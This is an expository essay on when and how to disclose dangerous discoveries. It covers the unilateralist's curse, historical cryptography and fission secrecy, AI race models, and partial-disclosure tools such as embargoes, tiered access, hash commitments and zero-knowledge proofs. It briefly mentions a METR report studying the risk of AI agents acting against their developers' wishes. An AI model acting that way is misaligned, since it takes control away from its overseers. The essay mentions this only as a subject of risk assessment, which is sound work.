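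If each of *N* people has an independent probability *p* of wrongly deciding to publish, the probability that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With five people and a 10% chance of error each, this is about 41%. With twenty people, it is about 88%. The calculation overstates the risk if they have all read the same evidence and tend to make the same mistakes. If the five always erred together, the probability would be 10%.

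Bostrom and colleagues give the hydrogen bomb as a possible example. In the late 1970s perhaps four governments knew how to make one, and each had decided to keep the mechanism secret. Staff at the magazine *The Progressive* pieced it together and published it. They thought the benefits of ending nuclear secrecy outweighed the risk of helping more countries build the bomb. Bostrom and colleagues say it may be too soon to tell whether the staff were wrong.

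One remedy is for the people who hold a secret to discuss it before anyone acts. But they may not know who the others are, and discussing a dangerous result can spread it. Someone who can't consult the others can still take them into account by assuming they have all decided against publishing, since only then would their own decision matter. In one version of the model, the true benefit and the errors in estimating it both vary around zero with a standard deviation of one. Someone deciding alone should publish if the estimated benefit is above zero. That threshold rises to 0.54 if one other person could also publish, and to 1 if three others could.

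The holders can also agree to follow a common decision even if they privately disagree with it. Bostrom and colleagues point out that letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias, though few people would accept such a rule. A majority vote would be more acceptable and more accurate. If five people each have an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that three or more are wrong is under 1%. Scientists have sometimes made this kind of decision by consensus. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. They agreed on guidelines at the Asilomar conference the following February.

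Requiring everyone's consent leads to the opposite error. Suppose that five companies must all approve a warning that would help defenders. Any one of them can block it, just as any permanent member of the UN Security Council can veto a resolution. If each company has an independent 10% chance of wrongly refusing, there is a 41% chance that the warning is blocked. A majority vote guards against both errors.

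Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was, is a difficult case for this reasoning. Most people with access to the papers would presumably have voted against releasing them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the unilateral acts that turned out well and forget the others. They also suggest a vote could include people outside the group that holds the secret. An online reply, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, is more favourable to acting alone. Another, *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, objects to treating the curse as a flaw in collective action that affects every kind of decision-maker.

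The Ellsberg objection is much more persuasive for unflattering findings than for dangerous methods. If a company's managers vote on whether to publish evidence that its product harms people, they all have an interest in withholding it, and adding more managers doesn't correct for that. They have less reason to be biased about whether to publish a method for attacking somebody else's electricity meters.

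### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

British government cryptographers once kept an important invention secret until other people had reinvented it. Before the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, and banks and armies sent these keys by courier. In 1969 James Ellis, who worked for the intelligence agency GCHQ, found a way to avoid sharing a secret key. In *Unsung Heroes of Cryptography*, Singh compares it to handing out open padlocks. Anyone can lock a message in a box, but only the recipient has the key. This is the principle of public-key cryptography, which now protects most communication on the internet.

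Ellis recounts in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that he wrote a secret report in January 1970 proving such encryption was possible, but couldn't find a practical way to do it. His colleague Clifford Cocks found one in November 1973, which relied on the difficulty of working out which two large prime numbers were multiplied to produce a given number. Malcolm Williamson then devised a way for two people to agree on a key while others listened.

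The principle stayed secret for a little over six years. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman presented it publicly in June 1976, and in April 1977 three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described RSA, a more general version of Cocks's method. GCHQ did not reveal that its staff had been first until December 1997, shortly after Ellis died.

GCHQ seems to have gained little by waiting. Singh (1999) writes in *The Alternative History of Public-Key Cryptography* that the computers of the early 1970s were too slow for the agency to use Cocks's method. Ellis defended the secrecy by arguing that cryptography is most valuable when adversaries know least about it. GCHQ also broke other countries' codes, so it presumably didn't want them to have better ones. But public-key cryptography is mainly a defence, so keeping it secret denied protection to businesses as well as foreign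 governments.

The inventors lost the credit, and Britain may have lost a lot of money. When Diffie and Hellman applied for a patent in 1976, Williamson wanted to reveal the earlier work and block the application. Senior managers overruled him, and by the early 1980s they had begun to regret it. In 1996 a buyer paid $200 million for the company that sold RSA products. GCHQ's rules kept any one employee from publishing unwisely, but they also let a few managers block a useful disclosure.

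The public probably lost less than the dates suggest, since businesses in 1973 would have had the same slow computers. It might have lost far more if nobody outside had rediscovered the idea. In *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, Schneier (1998) argues that GCHQ never understood what it had, because it overlooked digital signatures, which let people prove who wrote a message, and key management. He seems to be wrong about key management, since the cost of distributing keys to the armed forces prompted Ellis to start. But the academics saw more of the possibilities, as Ellis acknowledged when Diffie visited him in 1982: "you people did much more with it than we did." In his speech *Front doors and strong locks*, Robert Hannigan (2016), then director of GCHQ, admitted that the agency had not been keen to share its work with academics, and credited outside researchers and the internet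 industry with bringing strong encryption to the public.

### Differential cryptanalysis at IBM and the NSA

At about the same time, IBM was keeping secret a powerful code-breaking technique called differential cryptanalysis. The company had taken technical advice from the National Security Agency (NSA), the American counterpart of GCHQ, in designing the cipher that became the US Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977. *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994), written by one of the cipher's designers, revealed that they had known about the technique by 1974.

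An attacker using the technique encrypts pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way. Each time DES mixes part of a secret key into one message, it mixes the same part into the other, so the key cancels out when the attacker compares them. DES also passes the messages through substitution tables, which turn some differences into others more often than chance would. In one table, a particular input difference can produce only eight of the sixteen possible output differences, and it produces one of those eight a quarter of the time. With enough pairs, the attacker can use such patterns to work out the key.

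IBM chose its tables to keep these patterns weak. As a result, according to the outside researchers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, an attacker would need the target's own machine to encrypt about 160 trillion messages of the attacker's choosing, which is not feasible. IBM published the full cipher but, after discussions with the NSA, did not explain how it had chosen the tables. The explanation would have revealed the technique, which worked against many other ciphers.

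Outside researchers rediscovered differential cryptanalysis between 1988 and 1990, so the secret lasted about fifteen years. Coppersmith names ten members of the design team, including himself. If each had an independent 10% chance of publishing it, the chance that all ten would stay silent was only 35%. IBM's rules and the NSA's involvement probably made disclosure much less likely than that. This example is also subject to selection bias, because people write histories of secrets that lasted and tend to forget those that leaked within a month.

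DES users benefited from the secrecy, because IBM had protected them against the attack without having to tell anyone about it. The United States also kept an advantage over other countries in breaking codes, which Coppersmith gives as a reason for the silence. Designers of other ciphers were worse off, because they didn't know what to guard against. Two of the researchers who made the technique public did so by attacking FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese telephone company NTT.

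The silence also damaged trust in DES, as many people suspected that IBM and the NSA were hiding a deliberate weakness in it. Coppersmith wrote his paper partly to show that what they had kept secret was a strength, and Biham and Shamir's work supports him, at least on differential cryptanalysis. But for most of the twenty years before his paper appeared, users of DES had no good way to check whether the suspicion was justified.

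## Does revealing a breakthrough speed up rivals?

Rivals rediscover a secret result sooner if they know it exists. A developer that announces a breakthrough but withholds the details may therefore keep those details secret for less time. The announcement can give a rival proof that the result is possible, a hint about the method, and a reason to spend more money or cut its safety work.

Proof that a result is possible matters most for projects that a rival has considered and rejected. Suppose a laboratory could spend $10 million looking for a result worth $30 million, and thinks it has a 20% chance of success. The expected return is $6 million, less than the cost, so it doesn't start. If a competitor then announces the result and the laboratory raises its estimate to 90%, the expected return rises to $27 million and the project becomes worth funding.

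A hint about the method saves rivals time. If a laboratory has eight plausible approaches, only one of which works, and trying each takes a month, it will need four and a half months on average to find the right one by trying them in turn. If a remark in an interview rules out six of the wrong ones, the average falls to a month and a half.

An announcement can also change what a rival wants to do, even if it contains no science. Managers may hire more people and shorten their safety tests if they learn that they are slightly behind, or give up if they learn that they are hopelessly behind. Researchers have used game theory to work out which reaction to expect.

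### A race in which knowledge is dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. It then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

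For example, a team with a capability of 1.4 that takes every precaution scores 0.4. It loses to a team with a capability of 0.9 that scores 0.6 by choosing a safety level of 0.3, which means accepting a 70% chance of disaster.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 1, the team dislikes a rival's success as much as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level, under three conditions:

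- **No information.** No team knows anyone's capability, including its own. With two teams and full enmity, both choose a safety level of μ/2, or 1 if μ is 2 or more.
- **Private information.** Each team knows only its own capability, *x*. With two teams and full enmity, it chooses *x*/2, up to a maximum of 1, so weak teams take the biggest risks.
- **Public information.** Every team knows every capability, and the leader's safety depends on its lead over the second team, Δ.

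In the public case, if the leader chooses a safety level of *s*, the second team can overtake it only by going just below *s* − Δ. Winning is then worth about *s* − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). These are equal when *s* = Δ/*e*, so the second team has a reason to overtake if the leader's safety level is higher than that. With full enmity (*e* = 1) and a lead of Δ = 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster.

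For two teams, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Enmity (*e*) | Maximum capability (μ) | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |

Ignorance is safest in every row, because no team learns that it is weak enough to need to gamble. Public information is usually the most dangerous condition when capability matters a lot (large μ). If teams know only their own capability, only a weak team will be reckless, and it can win only if the other team is weak too. The chance of this falls as 1/μ². If teams also know each other's capabilities, two strong teams will cut corners when they are closely matched, and the chance of a close race falls more slowly, as 1/μ.

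The exception is the row with low enmity and a maximum capability of 1. Halving the enmity doubles the precautions a leader can take for a given lead, but raises those of a team that knows only its own capability by just a third. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggested encouraging teams to share information when enmity and the importance of capability are both low, and to keep it private when either is high.

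### Races that luck can decide

In that model, the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, dropped this assumption. They considered two states with scores *k*₁ and *k*₂, and gave the first state a probability of winning of

exp(*m*·*k*₁) / [exp(*m*·*k*₁) + exp(*m*·*k*₂)].

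The number *m* measures how decisive the race is. A state that leads by 0.2 has a 55% chance of winning if *m* is 1, 77% if *m* is 6, and 98% if *m* is 20. The earlier model is the limit in which *m* is infinite.

This changes the conclusion about public information. When a small lead barely affects the outcome, close rivals gain little by cutting corners, and both quickly restore their precautions. States that know only their own capability respond more slowly, because their rival is usually not close in capability and a small fall in *m* hardly changes their chances. In one example with high enmity, Emery-Xu and colleagues found public information riskier than private information only when *m* was above about 6. Throughout, risk was lowest, or tied for lowest, when no state knew even its own capability.

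They illustrate the effects with the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The United States believed it was behind and rushed to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had only four. Accurate public information might have calmed this race, but Khrushchev couldn't have provided any without admitting that he was bluffing.

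The launch of the Sputnik satellite that same year had the opposite problem, because it was a real demonstration to a rival that was close behind. President Eisenhower had not treated the American satellite programme as urgent, but after Sputnik he gave it priority, and the United States launched its first satellite four months later. These examples fit the model, but they are weak evidence for it because Emery-Xu and colleagues picked them to illustrate it.

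Whether an announcement makes an AI race more dangerous therefore depends on how close the competitors are, how much each dislikes the other winning, and whether a small lead is enough to win. The last is especially hard to judge. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect small leads to be highly decisive when a technology improves on an existing one in predictable steps, which describes a lot of AI development. But Google's lead in late 2025 lasted less than a year, so being first has not ended the competition so far. It might if a company's AI became good enough at AI research to widen the lead by itself.

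Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider a race in which the loser can cause a disaster, as could happen if every AI company tested its own dangerous models. This makes the race riskier under all three conditions, because each competitor bears the full burden of its own precautions but shares the benefit with the other.

In both models, capabilities are fixed, and competitors only use information to learn what they are. A real announcement can also make a rival more capable by showing that something is possible or how to do it. The models are therefore a guide to how an announcement affects safety work, but not to how much faster a rival would get the result.

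### Google's reaction to ChatGPT

ChatGPT changed Google's plans by showing how many people wanted to use a chatbot like it, but it taught Google little science. OpenAI released the chatbot on 30 November 2022 with a short blog post instead of a research paper. Google already knew that such a program was possible because it had its own conversational model, LaMDA, and its researchers had invented the transformer, the kind of neural network both systems use.

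Within about three weeks of ChatGPT's release, Google's managers had declared a "code red", according to The New York Times. In January 2023 the newspaper reported that Google planned to unveil more than 20 new products that year. Google also intended to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept, and it used an initiative called Green Lane to push fairness reviewers to approve products faster. The following month, an advertisement for Bard contained a factual mistake about a space telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day.

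OpenAI described its earlier model, GPT-3, in a detailed paper in 2020. By 2022 Google had trained a model about three times as large but had not put it on sale. The paper contained much more for competitors to copy than the ChatGPT blog post did, yet it was ChatGPT that made Google hurry its products through review. Amodei says he feared this kind of race when Anthropic held back Claude.

A company that announces a result without releasing a product would probably alarm its rivals less, since it would not reveal how many customers there were. If it also published the method, it might help its rivals' researchers more and worry their managers less.

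### From OpenAI's method to the Riemann hypothesis

In autumn 2026 an idea published by one AI company contributed to a famous result at another. On 6 October OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical papers produced with its AI. The most striking, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), proved a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof drew on techniques that two university mathematicians, Maksym Radziwiłł and Alexander Dunn, had pioneered.

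Six weeks later Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that he and Claude had proved the full hypothesis, and independent mathematicians confirmed the proof by computer the next day. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the timeline in Alpöge's note. The timeline starts with OpenAI's announcement of the "Stepanov determinant" on 6 October and ends 41 days later, on 16 November, with the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which extends the original to a wider family of functions.

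The name refers to the Soviet mathematician Sergei Stepanov, who in 1969 found a simple way to prove a related but easier statement. A polynomial can't have more zeros than its degree, even when repeated zeros are counted more than once. Stepanov built a polynomial with a zero repeated many times at every point he wanted to count, so its degree limited the number of points. This method is hard to apply to prime numbers because mathematicians detect repeated zeros by differentiating, and there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number.

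Alpöge calls his argument a descendant of Stepanov's. He had been combining two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and guided Claude to a similar situation in the full problem. Claude then proposed replacing the repeated zeros with a long chain of "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Studying the primes up to a million would require a chain of about a thousand lifts.

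Alpöge chose to start the timeline with a competitor's work, which is good evidence that the idea passed from one company to the other. It doesn't show that he would have failed without OpenAI. Stepanov's original argument had been public for more than fifty years, and *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that another mathematician, Alessandro Maria Masullo, had shared a draft of a separate proof with colleagues months earlier. Mathematicians are still checking Masullo's proof.

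OpenAI had published the mathematics but little about how its AI produced it. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) notes that only ten of the proofs came with the prompts OpenAI had used. Alpöge could take up the mathematical idea anyway, because he had a strong model of his own and knew the subject. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* says that, unlike other recent AI results, this one seems to have required the expertise of the person guiding it. Someone without that expertise would have gained much less from OpenAI's papers.

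The effect in this case was scientific progress, and almost nobody had a reason to want the Riemann hypothesis proved later. If the published idea had been a new way to break into electricity meters, the same speed would have been alarming, because a skilled rival might have turned it into something much more powerful in about six weeks.

Information about unpublished work may also pass between companies, though the evidence is disputed. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can break down. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI began working on the problem after learning that he and Alpöge were using a particular method on a related problem. OpenAI denied all the allegations, according to Scientific American. If Buckmaster was right, a hint about the method was enough to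 redirect a large research effort. In November he and Alpöge announced a stronger solution than the one OpenAI had published.

### Fission research and the missing papers

Scientists in Germany discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of uranium atoms, in December 1938, and physicists soon had to decide what to reveal to rivals. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, then in New York, saw that a chain reaction would be possible if each split atom released enough neutrons to split others. In February 1939 he wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris to warn that this might lead to bombs, and suggested that physicists stop publishing on the subject.

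Szilard and his friends persuaded a reluctant Enrico Fermi to agree to secrecy, and the New York researchers asked a journal to hold back their papers on neutrons. Joliot-Curie refused to join them. His team published evidence in March that fission released neutrons, and in April estimated that each split atom released three or four. The New York researchers then let their own papers appear. This was an early example of the unilateralist's curse, since one group's decision ended the secrecy for everyone.

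The April paper alerted governments. Two days after it appeared, the German chemists Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to their country's military authorities that an enormously powerful explosive might be possible. The paper made a bomb seem possible enough to merit official attention, though it didn't explain how to build one.

Szilard kept trying, and in 1940 he persuaded Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that pure graphite absorbed few neutrons and would therefore work in a reactor. In Germany, Walther Bothe measured impure graphite in early 1941 and concluded it was unsuitable. The German project relied instead on heavy water, which was scarce and came from a factory in Norway that the Allies later attacked. Historians disagree about how much Szilard's secrecy contributed to that choice. Another German physicist had identified the impurities, and army officials seem to have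 thought that purifying graphite would cost too much.

American journals also began to hold back fission papers in 1940, under a voluntary scheme organised by the physicist Gregory Breit. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute the earlier openness to the uncertainty of the race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so a small lead would have seemed to matter little. Uncertainty probably explains some of the openness, but Szilard had wanted secrecy from the start, and his colleagues' belief in open science was a major reason he didn't get it.

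The lack of publications then became a clue. In early 1942 Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist serving in the air force, visited a university library in Voronezh to see how foreign scientists had responded to his discovery that uranium sometimes splits spontaneously. He found no response, and noticed that the leading American nuclear physicists had stopped publishing on fission. Flerov concluded that their work had become secret, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge the Soviet Union to build a bomb.

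A calculation with invented numbers shows why this was a reasonable inference. Suppose Flerov initially thought there was a 10% chance that the Americans had a secret project. He had a 90% chance of finding no papers if they had one, but only a 5% chance if they didn't, because so many people had been working on fission. After finding no papers, he should raise his estimate to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.045), or about 67%.

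Stalin's government approved a small uranium programme that September. Flerov's letter may have helped, but Soviet spies had already obtained British plans for a bomb in 1941, so the silence was not the only warning. Soviet physicists could not learn from the silence how to build a bomb. They learned that partly from their own research and partly from further espionage.

If an AI company that usually publishes a lot suddenly stopped publishing on one subject, competitors might suspect a breakthrough. They might also notice that its specialists had gone quiet or moved to a new team. MIRI's rule of keeping most results private by default revealed less, because outsiders would have seen the same silence whether or not MIRI had found anything.

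### Revealing capabilities to slow a race

Secrecy can also lead rivals to overestimate each other. The Americans hurried to build the atomic bomb because they feared Germany would build one first, but the German project never came close. Albert Einstein, who had signed a 1939 letter warning President Roosevelt of the danger, told Newsweek in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail.

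A strong argument for revealing capabilities is that AI companies and governments can't easily agree to slow down if they don't know how far the others have got, and a government can't prepare for an ability it has never heard of. Although Armstrong and colleagues warn about too much information, they also observe that secrecy can undermine trust and make agreements harder to reach. They suggest that rivals could reduce enmity by sharing discoveries or merging their projects.

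Another model, in *The IAEA Solution*, describes a possible bargain in which the competitor that is behind agrees not to pursue one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact needs no outside enforcement if both gain more by keeping it than by breaking it. But when the rewards of leadership are high, it can prevent a race only if the gap between the two is of certain sizes. Emery-Xu and colleagues see a similar exchange in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries without nuclear weapons receive help with peaceful nuclear technology. That exchange is helped by those countries being able to see how far behind they are.

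AI companies have begun to ask for coordination. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep expanding its models at full speed for much longer. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* describes executives and researchers asking governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint they felt unable to manage alone. But OpenAI had released a powerful new model a few days before Pachocki's warning, and two days after the warning it announced the Navier–Stokes proof by a stronger, unreleased model. A competitor could have taken that week's news as a reason to slow down or as a sign that it was falling behind.

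The American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, drew the second conclusion. "We can't pause," he said, because the Chinese wouldn't, and nothing else would matter if they pulled ahead. In the race models, public information is most dangerous under the conditions Bessent was describing, high enmity and a decisive lead. The same disclosures might have more effect on a government that expected its rival to keep an agreement.

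Governments would need to know what the models can do and how fast they are improving, but usually not the training method. A developer could therefore support an agreement without giving rivals the most useful part of a result, although rivals would still learn what was possible. Governments would also need a way to check each company's account, as Khrushchev's missiles showed. They could require audits by independent experts, but Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed out that OpenAI had worked to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory audits in several states.

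## How can a developer disclose part of a result?

The simplest way to disclose part of a result is to choose who receives the details. The meter company could send its list of faults to the manufacturers, let selected researchers study its method, and tell householders only that a repair is coming. A developer can also use cryptography to let strangers check a claim about a result without seeing the result.

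### Advance notice

Advance notice is the "responsible disclosure" that security researchers already practise. In the meter case, the company tells each manufacturer about the faults in its own meters, agrees on a publication date, and waits while engineers write and test a repair. It announces the flaw when the repair is ready, so that customers know to install it, and publishes the technical details later. *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026), by the computer security company Trail of Bits, gives 30 days as the recommended gap between releasing a repair and publishing the details. That gap protects customers less than it used to because language models can now help attackers work out a flaw from its repair.

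Advance notice protects the details only for a while, because the public eventually learns everything. It can fail if a recipient leaks them or the company overlooks a manufacturer. It also requires somebody who can make the repair. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, estimate that up to 2.3 million bitcoins may be dormant and vulnerable to a future quantum computer. Some of their owners have lost the keys and can't move the coins to safety, so warning them wouldn't help.

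Microsoft gave advance notice of a flaw in the screening of synthetic DNA. Companies that make DNA to order check each request against known toxins and dangerous microbes. Microsoft's *Researchers find and help fix a hidden biosecurity threat* explains that Eric Horvitz, the company's chief scientific officer, and the bioscientist Bruce Wittmann found that AI could redesign a toxic protein so that it kept its structure but passed these checks.

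The team started the project in late 2023 and kept it confidential for two years, according to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*. *The Paraphrase Project*, a summary on Horvitz's website, describes how the team worked with four DNA companies to test and improve the screening software. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) published *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* in *Science* only after companies around the world had received the repair. The improved software caught far more of the redesigned proteins that were likely to work. The team redesigned the proteins on computers, so it demonstrated a gap in the screening but did not establish that the new proteins were poisonous.

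### Restricted access to data and methods

After the repair, Microsoft still had to decide what to do with its data and code, which could help someone look for sequences that the new software missed. Some of the people it consulted wanted full publication so that researchers could reproduce the work, and others wanted restraint. Microsoft published the paper and put the sensitive material behind a tiered access system run by the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit.

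The tiers depend on how much harm the material could do. The lowest holds summaries that carry little risk, a higher one holds sensitive technical data, and the highest holds the software itself. A researcher who wants access applies to IBBIS, giving their name, employer and purpose. A committee of biosecurity experts decides, and successful applicants sign an agreement that can forbid them to share what they receive. Microsoft also arranged for IBBIS to release material that stops being dangerous.

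This arrangement has an advantage over the restricted access that Anthropic offers to Claude Mythos, because the developer does not choose who sees the data. A critic of Microsoft's work could apply to IBBIS without asking Microsoft. But a committee can still misjudge an applicant, and may trust someone from a famous university more readily than an equally good researcher from an obscure one. If an approved reader leaks the data, nobody can take it back.

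The restrictions also can't stop a skilled attacker from repeating the work. Wittmann and colleagues used protein design software that anyone can download, and their paper shows that the approach works. The tiers mainly keep the material from people who could use a list of sequences but couldn't make one.

### Redacted outside assessment

A company can also let outsiders examine its confidential evidence and then censor their report. Anthropic did this with METR in autumn 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to the work for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and the use of AI.

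METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep out confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". It had the right to remove anything that was not already public. METR could not overrule these removals, but it could tell readers that Anthropic had removed something and whether the findings depended on it.

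METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

A reader can check part of this against METR's published estimate that benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. The published evidence therefore supports some acceleration and makes a doubling plausible, at least on benchmarks.

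It is much weaker on the cause. METR saw estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, but could only list them as things it was unable to describe. Readers who accept the 80% figure are trusting METR's judgement. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that a naive extrapolation put fully self-improving AI less than a year away, with no clear bottlenecks. He may be right, but that argument also relies on some of the evidence that outsiders can't inspect.

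METR's access let it catch a misleading statement. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the real figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed its early warning threshold.

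The company being assessed also influences what the assessors look at. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety research and making models more capable, but Anthropic dropped this check midway. METR takes no payment from the companies it assesses, according to Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. But it needs their permission to return, and it acknowledged that it could lose future access by criticising redactions. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

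Redactions don't always remove so much. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and METR said that, except where it noted otherwise, nothing important to its conclusions was missing. That report examined the risk of AI agents acting against their developers' wishes. A study of why one company's research is speeding up contains far more that a competitor could copy, so it was likely to lose more to redaction. If a second group had the same access, readers could at least compare two judgements. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, makes the more basic objection that people can't develop safety standards if they have to rely on judgements they can't examine.

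### Expert review under embargo

A developer may want specialists to check one technical result rather than make a general assessment. It sends them the details, and they agree to keep quiet until a set date, when the public receives both the result and their opinion of it. This gives the specialists time to catch mistakes before the result alarms anyone, and to prepare advice.

Every reviewer is another person who might leak the result. Anthropic briefed many cryptographers before it published a quantum algorithm for certain lattice problems, on which some newer encryption depends, and rumours spread before the announcement.

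Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing researcher, had heard some of the rumours. In *Now It Can Be Told* (2026), he explains that he refused to lie when readers of his blog asked about the subject. He told them he was almost certain there was a secret result, and that he had also heard much worse rumours, which he could neither confirm nor dismiss. The actual algorithm was no immediate danger, since it needed a large quantum computer and would apparently have been impractical even on one. Aaronson could not see why Anthropic hadn't released the paper once people were talking about it. By then, the embargo was holding back details that could have reassured people who had heard the alarming rumours.

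### Committing to a secret

Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur, was one of the people Anthropic had briefed. In November 2026 he posted a cryptographic hash of the paper's title so that he could later prove he had known about the paper, without revealing it in the meantime.

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string of characters, called a hash. With SHA-256, a widely used hash function, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. The same text always produces the same hash, but nobody knows a practical way to calculate the text from the hash, or to find two texts with the same hash. Someone can therefore post a hash today and reveal the text next month, and anyone can then hash the text to confirm that it matches. Cryptographers call this a commitment, because the person can't switch to a different text in the meantime.

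Hoskinson's commitment failed because people could guess the title. Michael DeBono used two AI models, Gemini and Fable, to generate plausible titles until he found one with the right hash. The title had sixteen words, but mathematicians assemble titles from a fairly small stock of phrases. If a title has eight parts, each with ten plausible wordings, there are 100 million possible titles, and a computer that tests a million a second can try them all in under two minutes.

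Hoskinson could have prevented this by adding a long random string to the title before hashing it. A string with 128 random bits, which takes 32 characters to write down, has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. Even if DeBono had guessed the exact title, he would have had to test it with each possible string to confirm it. Trying them all would take roughly ten billion billion years at a trillion tests a second. Hoskinson would later have published the title and the string together. Four random digits would have been too short, because they would only have made DeBono's search ten thousand times longer.

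A commitment proves that someone had a text by a certain date, but not that the text is true. A dishonest forecaster could post the hashes of ten contradictory predictions and later reveal only the one that came true. A manufacturer also can't use a hash to work out how to repair a meter. Commitments are most useful for claiming credit. A company withholding a result can post a hash of the full write-up, wait until the danger has passed, and still prove that it had the result first if a rival publishes, so it has one less selfish reason to publish too early.

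### Proving a claim without giving away the evidence

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a sceptic that a claim about secret information is true, while revealing nothing else about the information. In a common illustration, a colour-blind sceptic is given a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical, and suspects they are the same. The sceptic holds one in each hand, hides them behind their back, secretly decides whether to swap them, and shows them again. Someone who can see the colours will always know whether the balls were swapped, but a bluffer has a 50% chance of being right each time, and less than a one in a million chance of being right twenty times in a row. After twenty correct answers, the sceptic has good reason to believe that the balls differ, but still doesn't know which one is red.

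Computer scientists have extended this idea to whole programs. Trail of Bits gives the example of a program that adds two secret numbers and publishes the total, 5. Software can produce a proof that the program ran correctly. Anyone can check this proof without learning whether the secret numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

The meter company could replace the addition program with one that simulates a meter, and use its attack as the secret input. The proof would show that the attack cuts off the simulated supply, without revealing how. The method works only for claims that a program can test. It could not show that one of Microsoft's redesigned proteins was poisonous, because that takes a laboratory test.

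### Google's secret quantum circuits

Google's quantum computing laboratory, Google Quantum AI, published a zero-knowledge proof of this kind in March 2026. One of its researchers, Craig Gidney, had found a way for a future quantum computer to use fewer resources to break elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects Bitcoin and much of the internet's traffic. He had published similar improvements before. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026), he writes that this time people objected that the details might help attackers more than defenders, and that the proof was a compromise.

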